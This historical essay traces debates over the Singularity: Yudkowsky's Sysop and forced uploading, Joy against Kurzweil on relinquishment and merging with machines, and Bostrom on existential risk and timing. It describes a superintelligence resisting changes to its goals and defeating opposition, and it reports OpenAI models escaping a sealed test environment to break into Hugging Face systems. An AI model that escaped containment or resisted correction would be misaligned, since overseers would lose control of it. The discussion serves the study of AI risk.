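On the SL4 list that December, Atkins said that the purpose of a Sysop was to create the most perfect universe possible under the laws of physics. Jeff Bone doubted that anyone could define such a universe in a way everybody would accept. He added that safety always requires giving up some liberty, as was already clear from the security measures after the attacks of 11 September. He still supported the institute because he had not seen a better plan.

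In June 2002, Leitl objected that absolute enforcement was "intrinsically evil", whatever the rules and whoever enforced them. Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between making it impossible to shoot someone and threatening the shooter with life in prison, except that the threat works less well and causes more fear. But he called it "entirely evil" to alter people's minds so that they never planned to shoot. Leitl also warned that enforcing a fixed consensus would bring stagnation. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would learn how people improve their moral views and would keep improving its own.

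The comparison with prison works if the rules are right. People have sometimes got rid of unjust laws by breaking them, but nobody could break a Sysop's rules, so people could only try to persuade the Sysop to change them.

### Worley's version without a mind

Gordon Worley proposed a "Unix" version, named after the operating system, to avoid anything like a tribal chief. The layer with complete control over matter would not be conscious. Reality would follow certain rules, including one against harming people without their consent. Yudkowsky agreed that people would find this less frightening but thought it less plausible.

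Yudkowsky had given his reasons in September 2000, in a discussion of a similar system called "MatterOS". If the system were less than superintelligent, he wrote, somebody would write a superintelligence that would break in and take over. Programmers could not even secure the "sandboxes" meant to confine small Java programs, let alone a whole Solar System. He also thought that controlling such a system was too much power for any group of humans, himself included, because even benevolent people were not clever enough.

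By December 2001 he was asking what difference it made, except to human psychology, whether a Sysop, a mindless rule or an altered law of physics stopped one person from hurting another. There is at least one practical difference, because someone has to judge which kinds of coercion to block. A parent who drags a child away from a road, for example, is using force without consent but should not be stopped. A mindless rule could never turn against the people it protected, but its designers would have to foresee every such case.

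### Uploading people without their consent

In the Sysop Scenario, people may refuse to upload. Michael Anissimov, another transhumanist, had discussed a superintelligence that would save computing resources by uploading unwilling people into an imitation of their old surroundings without their noticing. In *Definitions of friendliness?*, Corbin (2002) hoped that an AI would be considerate enough to do this. He argued that everyone would be better off uploaded, whether they realised it or not, because life would seem the same but they would have no risk of dying and probably fewer red lights on the way to work.

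Yudkowsky called forced uploading "friendly, but not Friendly" when the alternative was extermination. He said the same of an AI that took 99% of the universe for itself and helped the humans in the remaining 1% whenever they asked. An AI that did either might treat people kindly, but it would not respect their right to decide for themselves. Bradbury also objected that forced uploading violated the Extropian principle of self-direction. He wrote that he had got out of one womb and would not climb back into one without a lot of thought.

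Samantha Atkins raised the case of a madman who will destroy himself and others but is too mad to agree to treatment. If enough of humanity were like this, a compassionate AI might at least keep a constantly updated scan of each person so it could bring them back after a calamity. Corbin thought it would be "no less than criminal" not to do so, and compared it to rescuing castaways from a raft.

But castaways normally want to be rescued, whereas these people have said no. The madman is a better example, though his case justifies stopping him from killing others, which a Sysop could do without uploading anyone. The backup scans are harder to judge. They need not change a person's daily life, but the AI would hold a complete copy of someone who might have refused to be copied.

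Leitl took the exchange as further evidence that people did not agree on what Friendliness required. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed they did. He said he needed to get the AI's structure right, and the AI would then get the content right. On that view, his own objection to forced uploading had no special authority. An AI that found Corbin's argument more convincing could upload everyone, and nobody would know if it did so seamlessly.

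### The end of the scenario and the dispute of November 2026

The institute grew tired of defending the Sysop idea. In August 2001 Brian Atkins said that it had removed nearly all references to the idea from its website months before and now used the term "Transition Guide", although the scenario was still in *Creating Friendly AI*. That December, Yudkowsky declared the scenario "junked" because a substantial minority of people could not hear it without imagining a ruler. He did not say that the arguments for it had failed. In 2004 he replaced it with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, while Ben Goertzel discussed his own version of an overseer, which he called "AI Big Brother".

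Whether to hand power to a benevolent superintelligence became a public dispute in November 2026. Teslo (2026) reported in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco saw a handover as one of the better outcomes. Two weeks later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had spoken out against a handover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving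 a car, and said that people should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its story. Amodei's stated principle would rule out a Sysop, since the main argument for one was security.

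## Bill Joy's call to stop and Ray Kurzweil's plan to merge with machines

People argued about the Sysop mostly on transhumanist mailing lists, but two other answers reached a much wider public. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies before anyone perfected them. Ray Kurzweil thought giving them up was neither possible nor right. He expected people to come through the Singularity by becoming part machine.

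Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and one passage disturbed Joy most. Its author argued that people might let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decided better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy then discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. He considered Kaczynski criminally insane but felt compelled to answer the argument.

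*Wired* published Joy's essay in April 2000. By July he had repeated his warning on CNN and at several Aspen Institute events, as Karin (2000) noted in a reply from the supercomputing world.

### Why Joy feared self-replication

Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons for two reasons. First, building an atomic bomb took rare materials and closely guarded information. The newer technologies would need neither, so a small group or even one person with the right knowledge could do enormous harm. Second, their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb, he wrote, "is blown up only once."

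Joy had learned from years of work on computer networks how easily copying gets out of control. On a network, the worst result is a disabled machine or service, but an engineered plague would do its damage in the physical world. Drexler had described artificial bacteria that could reduce the living world to dust within days, a disaster that nanotechnologists called "gray goo". Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start it.

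Robots might displace people even without an accident. Joy quoted Moravec's comparison with South America, where nearly all the marsupials died out within a few thousand years after the continent joined North America, because the northern mammals were slightly more efficient. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output.

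Joy had not always taken such ideas seriously. Physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, and he had expected chips to stop improving around 2010. In the summer of 1999 he learned that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. He concluded that computers could be a million times more powerful by 2030, which would take twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. That would be enough for the robots Kurzweil and Moravec imagined.

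Joy considered two alternatives before settling on his own proposal. Some people wanted to colonise space, but that would leave most of humanity behind, and the danger might follow the colonists. Others wanted shields, such as the defensive nanomachines that Drexler had proposed as an immune system for the planet. Joy replied that these might attack the life they were supposed to protect, and that nobody could build adequate shields in time.

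### Relinquishment and its precedents

Joy's remedy, which he called "relinquishment", was to hold back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Vinge had argued that a ban only lets someone else develop the technology first, but he had not considered a treaty with inspections. Joy did, and he looked to arms control for evidence that it could work.

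Joy used the history of the atomic bomb as a warning. The physicists at Los Alamos had started work for fear that Hitler would get a bomb, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered, and Joy put this down mainly to momentum. In June 1946 the United States submitted the Baruch Plan, which grew out of a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency, to the United Nations. The United Nations never adopted it, and the chance to prevent an arms race was gone within a few years. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs.

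Joy's hopeful example was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Biological weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so a country that developed them would be arming its enemies. The same reasoning applies to anything that copies itself, which makes biological weapons a better precedent for Joy's purpose than nuclear weapons.

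The ban on biological weapons is also a discouraging precedent. The 1972 treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme after signing it. The United States had given up a weapon it could do without because it had nuclear ones, whereas Joy was asking companies to give up products that might cure diseases and make fortunes.

Joy knew that checking compliance would be harder than it had been with nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests leave radioactivity that inspectors can measure, but a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes plagues. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings, along with new protection for companies' secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so caused them serious personal harm.

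Joy did not list the research that should stop or say who would decide. His plan depends on humanity agreeing about what it wants, and he regretted that people had not gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years. He offered no alternative if they failed to agree.

### Kurzweil's doublings

Kurzweil accepted most of Joy's forecast. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he recalled that organisers often paired them as optimist and pessimist, and that he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the technology was possible. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress. But he argued that the work would take only 25 calendar years because that rate was doubling every decade.

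Kurzweil did not show his working, but we get 100 years' worth of progress in 25 years if we count each decade at the pace it reaches by its end. The first ten years, at twice the starting pace, bring 20 years' worth of progress. The next ten, at four times the pace, bring 40, and the last five, at eight times the pace, bring another 40, for a total of 100. The same method gives 20,460 years' worth for the whole twenty-first century, close to Kurzweil's figure of about 20,000. If the pace rises smoothly instead of in jumps, 25 years bring only about 67 years' worth and the full hundred takes about 30 years, which hardly affects his conclusion.

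A bigger weakness is that nobody has a unit of "progress" that would show whether it was twice as fast in 2011 as in 2001. Kurzweil had much better evidence for computers. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought for 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and found that the doubling time had fallen from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2000. The trend continued through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Improvement in each kind levelled off as it neared its limits, and another kind took over. Kurzweil attributed the acceleration to feedback, because engineers use the latest computers to design the next ones and investors spend more as the machines improve.

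Kurzweil estimated the brain's power much as the Extropian FAQ had, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. This was too optimistic, since a top consumer graphics card in 2023 cost about $1,600 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations a second. That is several hundred times less computing per dollar than he predicted, although the gap is smaller for the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use. But large errors make little difference to a forecast of this kind. Kurzweil reckoned that even if the brain were a thousand times more complex than he thought, the date would slip by only nine years.

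For the software, Kurzweil expected researchers to scan the brain and copy its design. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, contained his two best-known predictions, which Fortune (2026) summarised as AI reaching human level around 2029 and people and computers essentially merging around 2045.

### Becoming part machine

Kurzweil thought people would keep up with machines by adding machines to themselves. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he pictured intelligent nanorobots throughout the body and brain. In his 2001 essay, he explained that billions of robots no bigger than blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and settle beside the neurons. They could detect when a neuron fires, make it fire or stop it from firing. They would signal to one another wirelessly, so they could connect distant neurons and attach artificial networks to the biological one. A person could swallow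 the robots and later order them to leave.

This was the most ambitious form of what Vinge had called intelligence amplification, but Kurzweil thought the only obstacles were size and cost. Scientists at the Max Planck Institute had already built transistors that exchanged signals with neurons and used them to control the movements of a living leech. He expected suitable nanorobots by about 2030.

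The biological part of such a person would soon be the smaller part. Suppose that in 2030 someone's implants do as much thinking as their brain, and that the implants double in power every year. By 2040 the brain would do only one part in 1,025 of the person's thinking. Kurzweil accepted this, and wrote that by the end of the century machine thinking would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human thinking. He still called the result human because it would have grown out of human civilisation.

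Whether the individual would survive is less clear, and Kurzweil's own thought experiments point to different answers. If someone scanned Kurzweil's brain and started up a copy while he slept, he would wake up as the old Ray, so the copy must be somebody else. If surgeons replaced his neurons a few at a time, all his friends would agree that he was still Ray. Yet the gradual procedure has the same result as making a copy and then killing the original. Kurzweil left the puzzle open. Joy thought it far more likely that humanity would be lost on this path, and that "the robots would in no sense be our children".

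Kurzweil expected that people who refused implants would be well looked after, because the superhuman minds would revere their biological ancestors and could satisfy these people's wishes with a tiny fraction of their power. He gave no argument that the minds would feel this reverence.

### Kurzweil's case against stopping, and his safeguards

Kurzweil thought Joy's remedy would do harm even if it worked. He argued that broad relinquishment would mean telling millions of people with cancer that researchers were cancelling their treatments. He also thought nobody could single out nanotechnology, because it was the result of countless efforts to make things smaller rather than one project. Like Yudkowsky, he expected a ban to leave the work to terrorists, and he added that the people who might have built defences would lack the expertise. He wrote that people "would have to repeal capitalism"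 to halt the process altogether.

Kurzweil did favour "fine grained" relinquishment, which rules out particular designs instead of whole fields. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed that nanotechnologists should not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had suggested a "broadcast architecture", in which machines have to get their copying instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them. A machine that escaped could then do damage but not multiply. Such rules guard mainly against accidents, and by 2005 Kurzweil conceded that a determined attacker could get round them.

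Kurzweil relied on defensive technology to stop attackers, and his test case was the computer virus. Computer viruses copy themselves too, and people had once feared they would destroy the networks they infected, but programmers had kept the damage to a nuisance. Kurzweil admitted that computer viruses seldom kill anyone. He thought this strengthened his case, because fewer people would release a deadly replicator and everyone else would work much harder to stop it.

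The comparison with computer viruses is also flawed because programmers can learn from each virus and repair the damage, whereas nobody would be left to learn from a replicator that killed everyone on its first release. Kurzweil later imagined nanomachines that spread unnoticed around the world and then destroy most living things in about ninety minutes. He therefore wanted a nanotechnological immune system in place beforehand. Joy worried that such a system might turn on its makers. Kurzweil replied that people sometimes get autoimmune diseases but would die within weeks without an immune system. That is true, but an autoimmune disease kills only one patient, whereas the artificial system could attack the whole planet.

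In 2005 Kurzweil acknowledged that none of these measures would contain an AI more intelligent than its keepers. His remaining safeguard was that the machines would share human values. He expected many competing projects to develop AI in small steps, customers to accept or reject each step, and the results to end up inside people's bodies and brains. He advised people to practise liberty and tolerance now so that the machines would inherit them, and he admitted that this was vague and not foolproof. The safeguard also assumes that beings with human values would be safe even if they were far more powerful. Vinge had worried that people with amplified intelligence would keep the aggression that evolution gave them, and a merger with machines would preserve a tyrant's values as faithfully as anyone else's.

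### The surge, the wall and the AI that gets there first

Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, questioned the forecast from a sympathetic position. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) discusses three possible meanings of "Singularity". The first is a wall beyond which nobody can foresee anything. The second is an "AI-Singularity", in which machines outpace humans, who have "no guaranteed place". More expected the third, a surge, which is a fast but continuous change that different people would go through at different times.

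Whether growth is exponential or becomes infinite in a finite time depends on how computing power is assumed to relate to knowledge. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Leaving out the constants, dW/dt = W, which gives exponential growth. Moravec had objected by email that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If computing power grows as the square of knowledge, then dW/dt = W². Starting from W = 1, the solution is W = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Kurzweil found that his own assumption also led to a square if spending on computers rose with knowledge. He had trouble imagining infinite growth, so he supposed that the real curve would stop just short of it.

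More objected on practical grounds that the curve might describe inventions better than their effects. Productivity clearly improved only in the mid-1990s, decades after businesses began using computers, because they first had to reorganise their work. As a consultant, he had often seen good software fail because a company planned badly or gave its employees the wrong incentives. He thought the slower parts of society would hold back the faster ones. He would say only that the Singularity should come between 2020 and 2100, most likely around the middle of the century.

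Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the trend, and that people who still ploughed with oxen had not slowed down Intel. This is a good answer about making chips, but it is weaker about using them, because a hospital has to retrain its staff before a new machine helps its patients. The delays More described would be welcome to anyone worried about safety, since they give people time to adapt. But More and Kurzweil both hoped for an early date because they wanted a cure for ageing and death. Kurzweil calculated that their estimates were perhaps five years apart.

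Neither of them examined the AI-Singularity closely, although it is the version that would prevent the merger. In his replies to More, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, after which people and machines would grow closer together until the Singularity, around 2045. If computing power doubled every year, it would increase about 65,000 times in those sixteen years. If the nanorobots due around 2030 came ten years late, people with unimproved brains would face superhuman machines. A developer can install a better AI on existing computers at once, whereas a brain implant has to go through medical trials. Kurzweil himself complained that American regulators delayed new treatments by five to ten years.

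Kurzweil could answer that the machines would be familiar to us, because engineers would have copied their design from human brains. But a machine that learns the way a person does could still have different values.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, complained that Kurzweil was interested only in predicting the Singularity and met any talk of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". Yudkowsky was replying to Goertzel, who thought Kurzweil was nudging events in a better direction by helping people understand them. The complaint was close to the truth on AI but unfair to Kurzweil's proposals on nanotechnology.

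### The Singularity Summits

The two sides nevertheless began to appear at the same events. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) shared the press release for a meeting that the Singularity Institute was organising with Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded the conference with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel.

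The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* preserves the programme, which covered most of the dispute. Kurzweil asked whether the takeoff would be hard or soft, Yudkowsky spoke on the intelligence explosion, Bostrom on AI and existential risks, and More on whether superintelligence would bring "superwisdom". The environmentalist Bill McKibben had argued in a book that people already had enough technology, and of the speakers, his views were closest to Joy's. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute called her talk "Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity".

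About 600 people attended the Summit in 2007 (Reason, 2007). In 2009, more than 800 came to the Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498 (Forbes, 2009). If everyone had paid full price, ticket sales would have brought in about $400,000. Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000 by then.

Press coverage of the Summits differed on which Singularity they were about. The *Reason* reporter explained the institute's aim of making AI friendly and relied on Yudkowsky for the history of the idea. *Forbes* wrote that machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses human intelligence", which is Kurzweil's version.

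### Kurzweil's dates and Altman's "gentle singularity"

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, Kurzweil again predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay critical of him, quotes his claim that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the machines.

The date of 2029 looks far more plausible now than it did in 2005, and some forecasters consider it late. So far, the merger has progressed more slowly than AI. Doctors use brain implants to treat Parkinson's disease and paralysis, not to make healthy people more intelligent, and nobody has built the nanorobots. Developers also built today's AI without first copying the brain.

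OpenAI's Sam Altman has revived the idea of a gradual singularity. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) announced that "the takeoff has started" and that it was much less weird than one might expect. He wrote, in a passage quoted by TechRadar, that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that "the merge happens slowly". This resembles More's surge, but Altman looked to developers rather than implants for safety. He wanted them first to solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what people want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated", as quoted in Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*.

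Wide availability protects people against a monopoly, but Joy had feared the power that new technology would give to extreme individuals. Altman's second step is therefore safe only if the first also produces AI that refuses to help such people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to reassure readers when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

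On 25 July 2026 Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and predicted that it would be "hugely positive" for the world. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, disagreed that it had arrived. They noted that days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kurzweil had hoped that machines would share human values because they came out of human civilisation, but these models did this despite having learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

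## Nick Bostrom on existential risk and the order of technologies

Joy and Kurzweil had argued about a few technologies at a time. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, wanted a general theory of the disasters that could end humanity's prospects, so that people could compare them and decide which to address first. He presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001 and thanked Joy, Hanson and Brian Atkins for their help with the published paper.

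### A definition and four kinds of disaster

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while a genocide is terminal but limited to one people. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It could either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" what that life could become.

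The definition does not mention human beings, so uploads or machines could count as survivors. A war that killed billions would not be an existential disaster if the survivors could rebuild, but a comfortable world that never developed any further would be. So would a ban like Joy's if it permanently kept people from becoming "posthuman", Bostrom's word for beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives.

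Bostrom named four classes of existential disaster, partly after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | An attack with nanotechnology, nuclear war, a superintelligence that kills everyone |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress |
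| Shriek | A posthuman world arises but achieves only a sliver of what is possible and desirable | A superintelligence with faulty goals, a selfish upload that takes over |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Competition that eliminates everything unproductive |

Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of both bangs and shrieks. In a bang, it might kill everyone in pursuit of a mistaken goal, like the AI in Minsky's Goldbach story. He tentatively ranked this fourth among the bangs, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. In a shriek, it might take over and carry out its faulty goals without killing everyone. A superintelligence could also cause a shriek without any programming error, by doing exactly what its owners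 wanted and imposing their peculiar values on everyone else.

The whimper could happen without anyone intending harm. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, and those that spent everything on growth would outcompete those that spent some of their resources on play. A society could tax the first group to protect the second, but a rival society without such a tax would then outgrow it. Bostrom concluded that the only escape might be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion with his Sysop, though he was worried about aggression rather than competition.

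People usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but this can't work for existential disasters because nobody gets a second attempt. In the journal version, Bostrom added that markets will probably underfund prevention, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. He considered it misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25%, a figure he based on overall judgement rather than a sum of separate estimates.

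Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since extinction is possible whatever anyone does, following maximin would mean enjoying the present as if extinction were coming.

Maxipok treats all okay outcomes as equally good, so it ranks a 90% chance of a barely acceptable future above an 89% chance of an excellent one. Applying it also requires deciding what counts as desirable, a question Bostrom left open.

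### Changing the order instead of stopping

Like Vinge and Kurzweil, Bostrom doubted that bans would work. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer can work despite some cheating, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying nanomachines might kill everyone. He thought people had more influence over how fast each technology arrives than over whether it arrives, and could therefore influence which comes first. His policy of "differential technological development" was to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. For example, governments might fund vaccines and delay work on germ weapons.

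Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could quickly design defences against nanoweapons, which would shorten the period in which attackers had the advantage. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that if it was important for the first superintelligence to be an uploaded person, nanotechnology might have to come first, because it would make uploading much easier.

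Suppose, to illustrate the argument with invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 30% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the later danger from nanotechnology to 2%, the chance is 0.7 × 0.98, or about 69%. But if nanotechnology comes first and researchers use the extra time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the chance is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Bostrom wrote that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, which may be true, but the size of those dangers could depend on when it arrives.

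Someone would also have to carry out the policy. Bostrom admitted that how much power "we" have over the order of technologies depends on how one defines "we". AI did arrive before molecular nanotechnology, but far more because of commercial investment than any plan for safety.

### Why the first goals matter

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) explained why people might get only one chance to choose a superintelligence's goals. His argument has three steps:

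1. The first superintelligence would plan better than people and could invent powerful new technologies, so it might be able to defeat any opposition.
2. Like the AI in Yudkowsky's example of the three goals, it would judge any change to its goals by the ones it already had, so it would not deliberately replace them.
3. It would therefore keep its original top goal and could stop anyone else from changing it.

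Bostrom gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist all attempts to change its goal. Bostrom wrote that a truly friendly superintelligence would also try to stay friendly, because someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend.

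The second step assumes a machine with one clearly defined top goal. Bostrom acknowledged that people may have no such goal, and he recommended giving a superintelligence one so that the argument would hold. The machine would then keep its goal permanently, whether that goal was good or slightly wrong. Yudkowsky had tried to avoid making such a mistake permanent by having the AI treat its goals as guesses. Bostrom suggested that programmers need not specify everything, because the superintelligence could work out what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for much longer. Yudkowsky centred his 2004 proposal on a similar idea.

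The importance of a superintelligence's first goals is a reason to take care, but Bostrom also saw reasons to hurry. A superintelligence could help end disease, poverty and ageing, and could protect people from nanotechnology. He concluded that the overall risk would probably be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Taking more care can cause delay, and Bostrom does not say in the paper how much delay a given gain in safety would justify.

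### How ten million years can be worth one percentage point

Bostrom gave a figure for this in another paper. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many lives are lost, in the sense that they never begin, while humanity delays settling the galaxies around it:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could use each star to power 10⁴² computer operations a second, or 10⁵⁵ in total.
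3. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at a time.
4. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹.

For readers who doubted that simulated people were possible, he assumed ten billion biological humans around each star. More than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives would then be lost for every second of delay.

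Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed, even though this argument appears to strongly favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically delay colonisation only by years or decades. Such a delay would lose only a tiny part of the future that extinction would eliminate entirely. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

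To see where this comes from, suppose the resources last a billion years and humanity has a 75% chance of surviving to use them. On average, it gets 750 million years of use. If a delay of *d* years raises the chance to 76%, the average becomes 0.76 × (1 billion − *d*). The two averages are equal when *d* is about 13 million years.

The number of lives cancels out of this calculation because it multiplies both sides equally. A critic who thinks Bostrom's population estimates are a trillion times too high can still accept the figure of ten million years. The result depends much more on whether a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. If a life's value falls by 1% with each year of waiting, the same percentage point is worth only about 16 months of delay.

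According to the wiki entry *astronomical waste*, Bostrom used his title to mean the loss from delay, but later writers who use the phrase to argue for giving priority to the long-term future typically mean the loss from extinction.

### The people who would die waiting

The ten-million-year figure depends on the assumption that creating new happy people is as valuable as helping those who already exist. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who are alive now or will exist anyway. If none of them would live to see the galaxies settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. He thought extinction would then be one very serious problem among others, comparable to world poverty and disease.

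But some people then alive might live long enough if a Singularity or a cure for ageing came in time. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%, and even that could be worth a great deal to someone who might gain billions of years of experience. Such people need the future to be safe and to come soon. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom had noted that on this view the 150,000 deaths a day were part of an existential disaster already under way. Even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a "shriek", because almost everyone alive when he wrote would have died before it.

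At that death rate, a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies only about a year of delay for people already alive, instead of ten million years. People who agree about every risk can therefore still disagree about whether to wait if they have different views on whose lives count.

### Do enormous futures swamp everything else?

Critics object that counting so many future people makes every present concern negligible by comparison. At 10³⁸ lives a century, a billion years would hold 10⁴⁵ lives, so reducing the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would save 10³³ lives on average, far more than curing every disease today. Bostrom accepted much of this, and wrote that reducing existential risk should be a standard utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

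The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gave a disturbing example in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. An American president learns that an unidentified person somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A nuclear attack on the whole country would kill about 80 million people. Taken literally, the arithmetic favours the attack if the future would otherwise hold more than 80 trillion lives. That is only eight seconds' worth at Bostrom's lower estimate of ten trillion lives a second.

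One reply is that such an attack could start a world war and so increase the risk of extinction by far more than one in a million. That is probably true, but by this argument the massacre is wrong only because it would increase that risk. Bostrom's own replies are better. He called Maxipok a rule of thumb, wrote that there are clearly moral aims besides preventing extinction, and allowed that ethical views that are only partly utilitarian might lead to different conclusions.

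But Bostrom defended the use of force in one extreme case. If dangerous nanomachines were about to spread and a country refused all regulation, he thought other states should first try persuasion and pressure, and then attack if necessary, even if that country had not attacked anyone. He required that catastrophe be highly probable and that the attackers use no more force than necessary, and he suggested compensating the country's people afterwards. These conditions would rule out the attack Häggström describes, but they depend on governments judging the probability honestly.

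On any ordinary view, a 1% chance of killing six billion people would justify a large effort to prevent extinction, even if we ignore future people, because it amounts to 60 million deaths on average. Counting future people, in their enormous potential numbers, makes a difference mainly when someone wants to justify a very long delay or claims a minute effect on the risk, and few people can know whether so small an effect would help or harm.

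### Bostrom's answer in 2026

In a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to the interests of people already alive. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison, because everyone alive will die without superintelligence, and 170,000 people already die every day.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. This limit is high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

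People could also wait while safety research reduced the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk shrinks. Bostrom's equations imply that it is better to wait as long as the risk exceeds (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + *r*). The table uses a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The first row follows the 2026 model. The others apply the standard of *Astronomical Waste* to the same risk, with resources that last a billion years.

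| Whose lives count | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | About 19% | 9 years |
| All future people, if nothing else threatens them | About 1 in 100 million | 169 years |
| All future people, with a 0.1% yearly chance of some other existential disaster | About 0.9% | 38 years |

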